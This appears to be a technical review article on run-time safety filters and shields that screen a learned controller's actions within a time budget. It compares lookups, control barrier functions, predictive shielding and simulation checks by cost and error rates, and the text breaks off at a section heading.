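# Choosing between cheap and costly safety checks on a learned controller's actions in real time

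## What screening a controller's actions involves

A learned controller is a trained policy whose outputs nobody has proved safe. Examples include a neural network that steers a car from camera images and a language model that issues commands to a computer. Engineers can use such a controller without trusting it by adding a *check*, a separate computation that accepts or rejects each proposed action before the machine carries it out. The component that runs the checks and replaces or blocks rejected actions is a *shield*, though control engineers more often say *safety filter* or speak of *run time assurance*.

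Screening must finish before a deadline, because a car keeps moving while a long simulation runs. Fast checks make more errors, but accurate ones may not finish in time. The shield's designer therefore has to decide which checks to run on which actions, and what the machine does if there is no result by the deadline.

### The loop

The machine repeats four steps. It observes its own state and its surroundings, the controller proposes an action, the shield checks the proposal, and the machine executes either the proposal or a *fallback*. A fallback is an action or stored plan kept ready, such as braking to a stop. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) treat the shield as a function that takes the current state and the desired action and returns the action the machine applies. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to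 stay as close to the desired action as safety allows.

That function doesn't use the controller's inner workings, so the controller can even be a person. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A shield called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

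The *control period* is the time between one action and the next, and the *time budget* is the part of it available for checks. (A language model that issues commands has no fixed period, so its budget is the delay its user will tolerate.) For example, a hypothetical small vehicle that acts 20 times a second has a control period of 50 milliseconds. Sensing, computing the proposal and driving the motors take half of that, which leaves a budget of 25 milliseconds. The vehicle has a fast check that takes at most 1 millisecond and a slower, more accurate one that takes at most 20.

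### What makes an action unsafe

An action can be unsafe before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but it will, whatever the driver does. They therefore separate the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules forever. A vehicle that can brake at 1 metre per second squared can still stop in time if *v*² ≤ 2*d*, where *d* is its distance from the wall in metres and *v* is its speed in metres per second. Two metres from the wall, its fastest safe speed is 2 metres per second.

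*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a less obvious example, a 100-litre water tank with an inlet valve that admits up to 2 litres a second. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is safe in itself, but opening the valve then could add 6 litres before the controller may close it again.

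A check must determine whether a rescue will still be possible after the action. In practice it usually tests only whether one particular fallback would still work, which is enough for safety. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the idea from control engineering to generative AI, contains a theorem that holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will succeed. A poor fallback makes the shield more restrictive, because the shield must reject actions that a better fallback could have rescued.

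### Why training and testing are not enough

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that punishing unsafe actions during this training increases safety but does not guarantee it, even when the trained controller has stopped exploring and takes the action it has learned is best. Training with a shield in place does not guarantee it either. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of scoring an action that the shield has overruled. If the controller is punished for the action, the final policy may still include it. If the controller instead receives the reward earned by the shield's substitute, it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe action. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training ends.

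Rare failures are hard to find by testing. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation sets stringent safety requirements for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single vehicle would need about 114,000 years to log that many. The alternative is to prove the controller safe in advance. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, report that most methods for doing this cannot handle networks as large as those in use, which may have millions or billions of parameters, and that designers cannot foresee every condition the machine will meet.

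Checking an action at run time is easier than proving the controller safe, because the check judges one action in one state, while a proof must cover every state the controller might ever meet. The check can also ignore performance, and engineers need not verify it again each time the controller is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a shield should raise confidence in a system but does not excuse having no confidence in the controller behind it.

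### Simplex: an untrusted controller and a trusted backup

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup controller, and a rule for switching between them. Musau and colleagues relay a comparison to a driving instructor's car, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can intervene using a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

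In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose the program has a fast sorting routine that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that somebody has proved correct. The fast routine may rearrange the list but may not add, delete or alter items. If it finishes before a timer runs out, the system makes a quick pass down the list to check that the items are in order, then outputs the result. If the routine is late or the order is wrong, the system uses bubble sort instead. The output is correct whatever the fast routine does, and would be even if a human did the sorting in its place.

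Physical control is harder because often no quick check can establish that a command is correct. Sha instead requires only that the command leave the machine in a state from which the backup controller can still recover. Boeing built the 777 along these lines. A sophisticated new controller flies the aircraft, and the secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can handle.

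Hobbs and colleagues write the switching rule as a short algorithm. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state is in a set that the backup is known to keep the machine inside, the algorithm executes the proposed action; otherwise it applies the backup's action. Safety follows by induction, because the machine starts inside the set, each accepted action leads to another state in the set, and the backup never leaves it.

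Defining the set is the hard part, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each use. They must also decide when to return control to the learned controller. If the rule does so as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Auto GCAS instead holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

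A safety filter can intervene in ways other than switching. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme, and the scheme can change without changing the other parts. Some filters compute the safe action nearest to the proposed one, so the vehicle brakes a little where switching would make it brake hard. This gentler intervention generally needs more computation and draws on the same computing budget.

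### Limiting the choice beforehand or vetoing it afterwards

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in two forms. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of the safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the controller has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Both forms rely on the same analysis. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) observes that one can build a post-posed shield from a preemptive one just by picking one action from its list, preferably the controller's own choice if it is there.

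The preemptive form has an advantage for a controller still in training, since the controller chooses which safe action to take. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two forms on problems such as cruise control and a voltage converter, and reports that the pre-shielded agents did better. But the pre-shielded agents had trained with the shield, while the post-shielded agents were given one only after training, which may explain part of the gap. The post-posed form works on a finished policy, which needs no information about the shield.

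Preemptive and post-posed shields also differ in how many verdicts they need, which may matter more when a deadline is close. A preemptive shield needs a verdict on every available action, while a post-posed shield needs one only on the chosen action. The extra verdicts add little delay if engineers have worked them out in advance, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, because the shield only looks them up. If the checks run live, the added delay can be decisive. If the example vehicle has ten possible actions, the faster check can screen all of them in 10 milliseconds, while the slower one would need 200. Nobody can list every command that a language model might type, so a preemptive shield could not check them all. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which the controller ranks actions and the shield takes the first safe one. The number of checks then depends on how far down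 the ranking that action is.

### Misses, false alarms and the model behind the check

A check can accept an unsafe action, which is a *miss*, or reject a safe one, which is a *false alarm*. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe actions that it accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe actions that it rejects. Which error matters more depends on the machine. A lift door that closes on somebody is far worse than one that reopens for no reason, so Hobbs and colleagues would have its designers tolerate false alarms and keep misses very rare. They report the opposite pressure for Auto GCAS, where one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

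A *sound* check never accepts an unsafe action, provided that its stated assumptions hold. Most of the risk is that they don't. Nearly every check relies on a model of how the machine and its surroundings behave, and *fidelity* is how closely that model matches reality. Könighofer and colleagues state that if the model leaves out something that matters to safety, the shield offers no protection against it. Even a model that is right about almost everything can miss an obstacle in the machine's way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, gives the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner takes that path, and by the time the error shows there may be no room left to stop.

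Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a check that rejects every action is sound. Musau and colleagues repeat an observation by Bak and co-workers that a safe switching rule is easy to design because the system can use the safety controller all the time. A system that does this may never do its job. For a road vehicle, the fallback might be to pull over and stop on the shoulder, which *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes as ending the task. Even a shield that mostly lets the controller act can be too strict. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) objects to filters that limit a machine to what a backup without learned parts could do, because some tasks are impossible without learned vision.

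A small false-alarm rate can also cause many needless interventions. The example vehicle makes 72,000 proposals an hour. If nearly all of them are safe, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 720 needless interventions an hour, or one every five seconds.

The aim is to accept as many safe actions and as few unsafe ones as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues use the term "minimum interference" for the goal of accepting safe actions. They prove that their shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with its model could go on to force a violation. The designers of Auto GCAS had to measure interference by testing pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

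### The decision problem

The designer has several checks, each with a known worst-case running time, miss rate and false-alarm rate, and must choose which to run, in what order, and when to stop, so that the total running time fits within the time available. The designer must plan with worst-case times because a check that is fast on average can still be late when it matters. A check that has not finished by the deadline counts as a rejection, as with Sha's timer.

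Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is unsafe, and let *M* and *F* be the miss rate and false-alarm rate of the whole procedure. Let *H* be the loss from executing an unsafe action and *K* the loss from falling back needlessly. Compared with a perfect check, the expected loss per proposal is

*p* · *M* · *H* + (1 − *p*) · *F* · *K*,

and the designer wants this to be small, on condition that no path through the procedure takes longer than the budget. Always falling back gives (1 − *p*) · *K*, and accepting everything gives *p* · *H*. A set of checks earns its place only if it beats both. *M* and *F* do not follow from the rates of the individual checks by simple multiplication, because checks that read the same sensors will often fail on the same actions. Where a single miss could kill somebody, a designer may prefer to set a ceiling on *M* and then make *F* as small as possible.

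For the example vehicle, the arithmetic looks like this. The second-choice action is the next one on the controller's ranking.

| Checks run, in order | Worst-case total | Fits in 25 ms? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, then costly, on the first choice | 21 ms | Yes |
| Costly on the first choice, which fails; costly on the second choice | 40 ms | No |
| Cheap on the first choice, which fails; cheap, then costly, on the second choice | 22 ms | Yes |
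| Cheap, then costly, on the first choice, which fails only the costly check; cheap on the second choice | 22 ms | Yes, but the second choice gets only a cheap check |

There is time to run both checks on a single proposed action, so their order matters mainly when that action fails. If the fast check runs first and rejects the action, there is still time to run the slow check on the second choice. If the slow check runs first, only 5 milliseconds remain, and the vehicle must either accept the second choice based on the fast check alone or brake.

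Researchers have worked on the parts of this problem in separate fields, including run time assurance, simulation, the theory of when further computation is worthwhile, and, more recently, permissions for software agents. No published system seems to combine all four.

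## The kinds of check and what each costs

All of these checks test whether a rescue would still be possible, but they differ in how much computation they leave until run time. The fastest look up an answer that engineers worked out before the machine ran, while the slowest search through possible futures and must finish before a deadline.

One situation makes them easier to compare. Suppose the example vehicle can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared. It is 2 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 1.9 metres per second, and its controller proposes to accelerate as hard as it can for the next 50 milliseconds. That would leave it 1.904 metres from the wall at 1.95 metres per second. It needs 1.901 metres to stop from that speed, so the proposal is safe, though only by about 2.5 millimetres. (A real shield would insist on a larger margin.)

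### Looking up the next state

Engineers first describe the set of states from which the machine can stay safe, using a function *h* that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. At run time, the shield predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and computes *h* for that state. For a vehicle approaching a wall at speed *v* from distance *d*, the stopping condition from Hobbs and colleagues gives *h* = 2*d* − *v*². The proposed acceleration leads to a state where *h* is about 0.005, so the shield accepts it after a handful of multiplications.

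If the check accepts a command, the machine can stay in the set from then on, provided that the sensors measure the current state correctly and the model predicts the next state correctly. The set must also be *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, some permitted command keeps the machine inside.

For the wall, a short formula describes the largest such set exactly. Usually engineers have to settle for a smaller one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped mass on a spring, whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. They use an oval region that fits inside those limits. A mass at position 0.95 with velocity −0.5 is already moving back toward the middle and never breaks a limit, but it lies outside the oval, so the check would raise a false alarm and reject an action that led there.

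The computation needed to find a set grows quickly with the number of state variables. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, report that one of the more general methods, which solves a partial differential equation over all states, is typically practical only below six variables. They tried a classical method on a chain of five pendulums, which has ten state variables, and it had not finished after 24 hours. A method that approximates the set with a symmetric shape built from 50 vectors took about one second.

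Engineers can also train a neural network to represent the set. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* for a robot arm with four moving joints. Given the arm's posture and direction of motion, their network estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop safely. Producing the 600,000 training examples and training the network took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine. However, the network only estimates the set, and Lunardi and colleagues point out that the guarantee disappears if the set is not exactly control invariant. Shrinking the set doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee, because the only safe path from a state in the smaller set may lead outside it.

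A lookup's running time depends on the formula. For a quadcopter flown by a neural network, an earlier method predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a single comparison. Its shield computes the command a simple linear controller would give, −0.48*η* − 1.29*ω*, where *η* is the craft's angle and *ω* its angular velocity. It accepts the network's command if the two commands differ by no more than 0.59.

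In tests on eight simulated systems, run on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 processor, shields of this kind added less than half the delay of the polynomial shields and intervened less often. Neither kind let a violation through in 1,000 runs of each system, while the unshielded networks broke a rule in 7.9 per cent of runs. But the faster shield gives a weaker guarantee when it accepts a command. Shi and colleagues verified the linear controller but chose the threshold of 0.59 by trying values in simulation, so no proof covers a network command that differs from the linear one by, say, 0.5.

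### Control barrier functions

A plain lookup lets the controller do as it likes up to the edge of the safe set, then intervenes abruptly. A *control barrier function* uses the same kind of function *h* but also limits how fast it may fall. The method applies to machines whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the state changes without one, and *G* describes the command's effect. The condition is

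*L*<sub>f</sub>*h*(*x*) + *L*<sub>G</sub>*h*(*x*) *u* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. Its first term is due to *f* and its second to the command. On the right, *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, so *h* can fall quickly deep inside the set but cannot fall at the edge.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, gives the filter in its standard form, as a small optimisation problem:

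minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>proposed</sub>‖² over all permitted commands *u* that satisfy the inequality.

If the proposed command satisfies the inequality, the computation returns it unchanged; otherwise, it returns the nearest command that does. The same computation therefore checks the proposal and finds any replacement needed. Because *u* enters the inequality linearly, the problem is normally a quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle.

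For the vehicle and the wall, the inequality becomes −2*v* − 2*vu* ≥ −*α*(2*d* − *v*²), where *u* is the acceleration. With *α*(*h*) = *h*, the inequality allows an acceleration of at most −0.90, so the filter makes the vehicle brake almost fully, although the lookup accepted the same proposal. With *α*(*h*) = 20*h*, the limit rises to 1.05 and the proposal passes. The designer uses *α* to choose between early, gentle corrections and late, hard ones. Early corrections reject more safe actions.

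Wabersich and colleagues use a version for controllers that act in steps, in which *h* at the next step must be at least (1 − *s*) times its current value. Setting *s* to 1 reduces this to the plain lookup. With *s* at 0.05, the vehicle may use up at most 5 per cent of its remaining margin in each step.

If every command satisfies the inequality, the machine never leaves the set. The proof assumes an exact model, full knowledge of the state, and a barrier function for which some permitted command always satisfies the inequality. It also assumes that the command changes continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for a whole control period. Lunardi and colleagues note that nobody has a general method for constructing barrier functions for nonlinear systems.

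An obvious choice of *h* may not work. For example, if the designer used the distance *d* as the barrier, its rate of change would be −*v*, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the filter couldn't use the inequality to choose between commands. Engineers handle such cases with second derivatives, which take more computation.

Kamaldar timed the whole filter on an ESP32-S3, a microcontroller running at 240 megahertz. For a car model with four state variables, the barrier was a neural network with 1,249 parameters. The fastest version of this filter took a median of 49 microseconds, and the longest of 1,000 runs took 56. A filter for a pendulum, which needed second derivatives, took a median of 273 microseconds in its fastest version.

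Kamaldar did not verify that the trained networks were valid barriers, so these times are for the arithmetic of a filter that nobody has proved safe. At 285 of the 1,000 random states in the pendulum test, no permitted command satisfied the inequality, and the program returned the one that came closest to satisfying it.

The motor-drive filter of Wabersich and colleagues has a firmer time limit, since the controller acts every 150 microseconds. The motor's state consists of two currents. They solved the optimisation problem in advance for every possible input, which divided the inputs into 127 regions with a simple formula for each. At run time, the filter only has to find the right region and apply its formula. On a dSPACE1007 control computer this took 14.5 to 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on *s*, and at most 28.04, less than a fifth of the time available. For the ten-variable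 pendulum chain they solved the problem at run time, with 55 unknowns, which took 3.4 milliseconds on average.

### Simulating the action and then a backup

The shield doesn't need a large precomputed set if it has a backup policy, such as full braking. In *model predictive shielding*, the shield simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated machine reaches a state that engineers already know to be safe, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy to the real machine, which the simulation for the last accepted action showed to be safe.

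For the example vehicle, this means accelerating for one step and braking for 39, stopping 2.5 millimetres from the wall, so the shield accepts the action. The lookup gives the same result because full braking is the best backup available. If the backup braked at only 0.9 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 2.11 metres to stop, and the shield would have to reject the same action.

To accept an action, Hobbs and colleagues require that its simulated path break no rule and end in a *backup set*, a small set of states that the machine can stay in indefinitely. For a car, this might be standing still in a safe place. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so they use circles that they can fly safely for as long as necessary. Spacecraft can use safe orbits.

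Lunardi and colleagues mention two advantages of the method over barrier functions. Engineers don't have to certify the backup policy in advance, because the simulation checks each time whether it works, and they don't need a differentiable model.

The model must, however, be accurate for the whole recovery, not just one step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery gets longer. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points along the path. At 1.95 metres per second, the vehicle travels almost 10 centimetres between points 50 milliseconds apart, so the check could miss a thin post. Shorter time steps reduce this danger but take longer to compute.

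A shield can test more than one backup manoeuvre. The F-16's ground-collision system has one, but a related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine. Each extra manoeuvre requires another simulation, but it may let the shield accept an action it would otherwise have rejected.

Chance disturbances multiply the work much faster. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, run the recovery many times with random disturbances. Apart from logarithmic factors, their running time grows as

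*T* · *τ* / *ε*²,

where *T* is the number of steps in the recovery, *τ* is the time to simulate one step, and *ε* is the error that the designer will tolerate. Reducing the tolerated error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations. To save time in practice, Li and Bastani reuse some results from earlier steps. They acknowledge that such shortcuts may weaken the guarantee, but report little effect on safety in their experiments.

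Lunardi and colleagues say long simulations can be too slow for real-time use, even without random disturbances. They add that a controller that does not account for the safety rules may trigger the backup so often that the machine performs its task poorly.

### Searching for a safe continuation

A vehicle with no room to brake may still have room to steer. Model predictive shielding with a braking backup would reject an action that leads there, while a *predictive safety filter* might find the swerve. It searches over whole sequences of commands. For a machine with linear dynamics, the problem in Wabersich and colleagues' formulation is to choose commands *u*₀, …, *u*<sub>N−1</sub> that

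- minimise the distance between *u*₀ and the proposed command,
- start from the current state *x*₀ and follow the model *x*<sub>i+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>i</sub> + *Bu*<sub>i</sub>,
- keep every state and command within its limits, which the designer tightens to leave room for disturbances, and
- end with *x*<sub>N</sub> in a terminal set, from which the machine can stay safe.

Only the first command affects the quantity to minimise. The others show that a rescue exists. If *u*₀ equals the proposal, the filter has found a complete safe plan that begins with the proposed action. The guarantee depends on the model, the allowance for disturbances and the terminal set. A rejection is weaker evidence, because the solver may run out of time or miss a plan that exists, especially for nonlinear machines.

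The terminal set prevents the search from choosing a plan that looks safe only because it ends just before the crash. Lunardi and colleagues measured its effect in simulation with predictive controllers that plan the task rather than filter another controller's actions. A robot arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground from 400 starting positions. Almost 70 per cent of attempts failed with a horizon of 15 steps and no terminal condition.

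When the plan had to end at a standstill, no attempt failed, but the arm moved so cautiously that a measure of its tracking error and effort was over 30 per cent above the optimum. With the learned safe set as the terminal condition and a longer horizon, this excess was 15 to 18 per cent. With a wide enough margin on the learned set, the best variant failed in under 2 per cent of attempts. The learned set was larger and improved performance, but a few failures remained because it was learned.

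Searches of this kind take milliseconds. Wabersich and colleagues simulated a filter for a car's steering at 30 kilometres per hour, with six state variables and a horizon of 80 steps, or four seconds. The filter combined the search with an adjustable barrier and took 5.95 milliseconds per step, compared with a control period of 50 milliseconds.

They also trained a neural network to approximate the barrier. This version still took 5.47 milliseconds because the program tried 128 steering commands. Its main benefit was a predictable running time, but it weakened the guarantee from staying inside the safe set to converging to somewhere near it.

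Lunardi and colleagues' robot arm had a control period of only 5 milliseconds, so they ran one solver iteration per step instead of waiting for the solver to converge. The 99th-percentile computation time was between 4.15 and 4.78 milliseconds for four of the five controllers they timed, but 7.76 milliseconds for the fifth, which is longer than the control period.

A half-finished solution may break the limits it is supposed to respect, so the program checks each new plan and keeps the previous one if the new plan fails. It doesn't recheck the learned-set condition, because Lunardi and colleagues found that doing so made the arm abort unnecessarily. As a result, the program loses part of the mathematical guarantee under time pressure.

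### Simulators and learned predictors as judges

The methods so far require engineers to write down what counts as unsafe. This may be hard for a robot crossing rough ground, although a simulator can show the robot tipping over. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) presents a way to use such a simulator as a check.

One check relies on the assumption that unsafe states are impossible to leave, as when a robot has broken or fallen into a hole. A program simulates the proposed action, then tries many sequences of commands to find a way back to the previous state. If it finds one, the new state can't be unsafe, so the program accepts the action. If the first state is known to be safe, every accepted action leads to another safe state.

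Pflueger and Everett tested this with a simulated robot among 15 obstacles, over 300,000 runs of up to ten steps. The program accepts a return that comes within a set distance of the earlier state. It gave 264,064 false alarms with a distance of 0.075 and 27,974 with a distance of 0.15, or about 9 per cent and 1 per cent of the verdicts if every run lasted ten steps. There were no misses with either setting, although the larger distance makes them more likely in principle. The search also used the robot's true equations of motion, so the absence of misses doesn't show how the method would do with a slightly inaccurate simulator.

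Checking that a machine with momentum can return to its earlier state can require a long simulation. After the proposed acceleration, the example vehicle could stop in just under two seconds. To return to its earlier position and speed, it would have to stop, reverse several metres and drive forward again. This would take at least 7.75 seconds, or 155 simulated steps, even if the vehicle could accelerate as well in reverse as it does forward. The program would also have to find the manoeuvre by trial.

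If there is no simulator, a program can learn to predict from recorded data. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)*, fit a single linear model to a robot's behaviour, then check a barrier condition several steps ahead. They measure the model's largest one-step error, *ε*, on data that they kept out of the training. For each safety rule, they then widen the margin at step *j* by

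*E*<sub>j</sub> = *ε* (‖*p*ᵀ‖₁ + ‖*p*ᵀ*A*‖₁ + … + ‖*p*ᵀ*A*<sup>j−1</sup>‖₁),

where *p* describes the direction of the rule's boundary and *A* is the learned matrix that carries the state from one step to the next. The sum adds up errors from earlier steps, each magnified or reduced by the dynamics since. If each step can be off by 1 centimetre and errors neither grow nor shrink, the extra margin 30 steps ahead is 30 centimetres. If errors grow by 10 per cent per step, it is about 1.6 metres, which may leave hardly any action that the check can accept.

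In training runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the best of three rival training methods averaged 1,221 safety violations, compared with 111 with this shield. Ambadkar and colleagues call the interventions sound, but they are sound only if no later error exceeds the largest one in the held-out data. Setting such an allowance for error properly is a calibration problem. Larger errors may partly explain the remaining violations, particularly as the robot's behaviour was changing during training.

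Some learned models estimate their own uncertainty. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of what different kinds can support. A Gaussian process, which gives a range of likely values with each prediction, can support a guarantee that the machine stays within its limits with a stated probability. According to the same table, a related method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if its building-block functions don't suit the system.

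### Work done in advance and work done live

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lookup is a special case of simulating a backup, in which the path to the backup set has only one point. Between the two extremes, a designer can trade offline work for online work.

If the vehicle's engineers know only that standing still is safe, the shield needs 40 simulated steps to accept the proposed acceleration. If they have also established that the vehicle is safe at up to 1 metre per second when it is at least half a metre from the wall, the simulation can end after 20 steps, when the vehicle has slowed to that speed. A shield that only checked whether the next state was in the stored set of safe states would reject the proposal, because the vehicle would be moving at 1.95 metres per second. With the same stored set, this lookup is faster than the simulation but rejects some actions that the simulation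 would show to be safe.

Work done in advance can also go out of date. Lunardi and colleagues' learned set depends on where the obstacles are, so they would have to recompute it if somebody moved the ball. A simulation needs only the ball's new position. This is probably the strongest reason to check live when a machine works among people or traffic.

For small systems with only microseconds available, Wabersich and colleagues recommend explicit sets, with the optimisation solved in advance. For systems with roughly 10 to 50 state variables and milliseconds available, they recommend the approximate shapes they used for the pendulums. They reserve the full search for cases where an explicit set is unavailable or too complicated, and suggest a learned approximation when there is no time to run a solver.

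### Reading the measured times

Times from different papers are not directly comparable, because they come from different processors and systems of different sizes and measure different quantities. The 28.04 microseconds for the motor is an upper limit over all 127 regions. Kamaldar's 56 microseconds is the longest time he observed, and he says explicitly that it is not a bound. The 3.4 milliseconds for the pendulum chain is an average with a standard deviation of 1.7 milliseconds, which means that many steps took considerably longer. A designer planning for the worst case can use only the motor figure as it stands, and only for that motor on that hardware.

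A check's implementation can affect its speed as much as the method does. On the same chip and with the same barrier network, Kamaldar's fastest version had a median of 49 microseconds, while one that allocated new memory at each call took 145. Engineers therefore have to time the finished check on the machine that will run it. The table's measurements give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | What an acceptance means | Main assumptions | How the cost grows | Measured example |
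|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-set lookup | The next state is in a set that the machine can stay inside | Correct set; accurate model for one step | Online, with the size of the formula; offline, steeply with the number of state variables | Linear test added less than half the delay of a polynomial one, Xeon E5-2698 (Shi and colleagues) |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin is not shrinking too fast | Valid barrier; accurate model; frequent updates | With the size of the barrier function and the number of commands | 2 state variables, dSPACE1007: worst case 28.04 µs (Wabersich and colleagues). 4 state variables, ESP32-S3: longest observed 56 µs (Kamaldar) |
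| Model predictive shielding | One particular backup would still work after the action | Accurate model for the whole recovery; safe end state | With recovery length, time per simulated step and number of runs | No measured time; the worked example needs 40 simulated steps |
| Predictive safety filter | Some safe plan begins with this action | Accurate model; valid terminal set; solver meets the limits | With the horizon and the numbers of state variables and commands | 6 state variables, 80 steps, computer not named: 5.95 ms, including an adjustable barrier (Wabersich and colleagues) |
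| Search in a general simulator | The machine can return to an earlier safe state | Accurate simulator; unsafe states impossible to leave | With the length of the way back and the number of sequences tried | No time reported (Pflueger and Everett) |
| Learned predictor | The predicted path is safe after an allowance for error | Future errors no larger than those in the held-out data | With the horizon and the number of safety rules | No time reported (Ambadkar and colleagues) |

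## How wrong a cheap check can be, and how to allow for it

Most of the faster checks in the table save time by using models that leave something out. Designers can still rely on such a check if they know how far its predictions may be from the truth and keep the machine at least that far from danger. They can sometimes prove a limit on the error, but more often they have to estimate one from data, which gives a weaker guarantee.

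### Where the errors come from

The proposal in the earlier example left the vehicle with only 2.5 millimetres to spare, and ordinary modelling errors are far larger than that.

Simplified dynamics are one source of error. Some filters assume that a machine can change speed instantly, and let it approach an obstacle at a speed of up to *k* times its distance, where *k* is a gain that the designer chooses. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained controllers behind such a filter on a simulated mass that, like the example vehicle, can accelerate or brake at no more than 1. The mass stayed within its limits in 99.95 per cent of runs with a gain of 0.5, but in none with a gain of 3, because the filter intervened too late. At 1.9 metres per second, the example vehicle needs 1.8 metres to stop, but a filter with a gain of 3 would not intervene until the wall was 63 centimetres away.

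Coarse time steps cause errors even if the physics is right. A simple simulator might update the speed every 50 milliseconds, then move the vehicle at the new speed for the whole step. A braking vehicle is going faster than that until the end of the step, so the simulator underestimates how far it travels. From 1.95 metres per second, the simulated vehicle stops in 1.85 metres, when the true distance is 1.90. The difference is about twenty times the room the proposal had to spare.

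A simulation with a short horizon may end before the crash. At 3 metres per second and 2.6 metres from the wall, the vehicle can no longer stop in time, but after one second of simulated braking it is still 10 centimetres short of the wall. A longer horizon gives the other errors more time to build up, which is partly why Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) usually predict only one or two steps ahead in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*.

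The model's parameters can also be wrong. If a damp floor reduces a vehicle's braking from 1 to 0.9 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 21 centimetres more to stop than the model predicts.

*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes two errors that remain even after engineers tune a simulator's parameters: physical effects that the simulator omits, and differences between the real surroundings and what the robot's sensors detected. Because of the second error, engineers may carefully tune a simulator to the wrong terrain. In an extreme case, a hazard such as a glass door is missing from the map entirely, and a margin meant for errors of a few centimetres would not cover it.

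### Why average accuracy says little

Suppose a vehicle's controller proposes 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,900 are safe actions in open space, and the check judges all of them correctly. The other 100 are close calls, 50 safe and 50 unsafe, and the check misjudges 25 of each. It is right 99.5 per cent of the time but accepts half of the unsafe actions.

Close calls may also be more common in use than in a test set, because the best way to do a task often runs along the edge of the safe set. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the mass, their own controller got its high score by braking only near the boundary.

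In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore use the miss rate for collisions as their main safety statistic. Their system reduced it from 0.21 to 0.14 in simulated manipulation tasks. They describe this as a comparison "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall for collisions is one minus the miss rate. Even at 0.14, the learned model failed to predict about one collision in seven.

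### From an error bound to a margin

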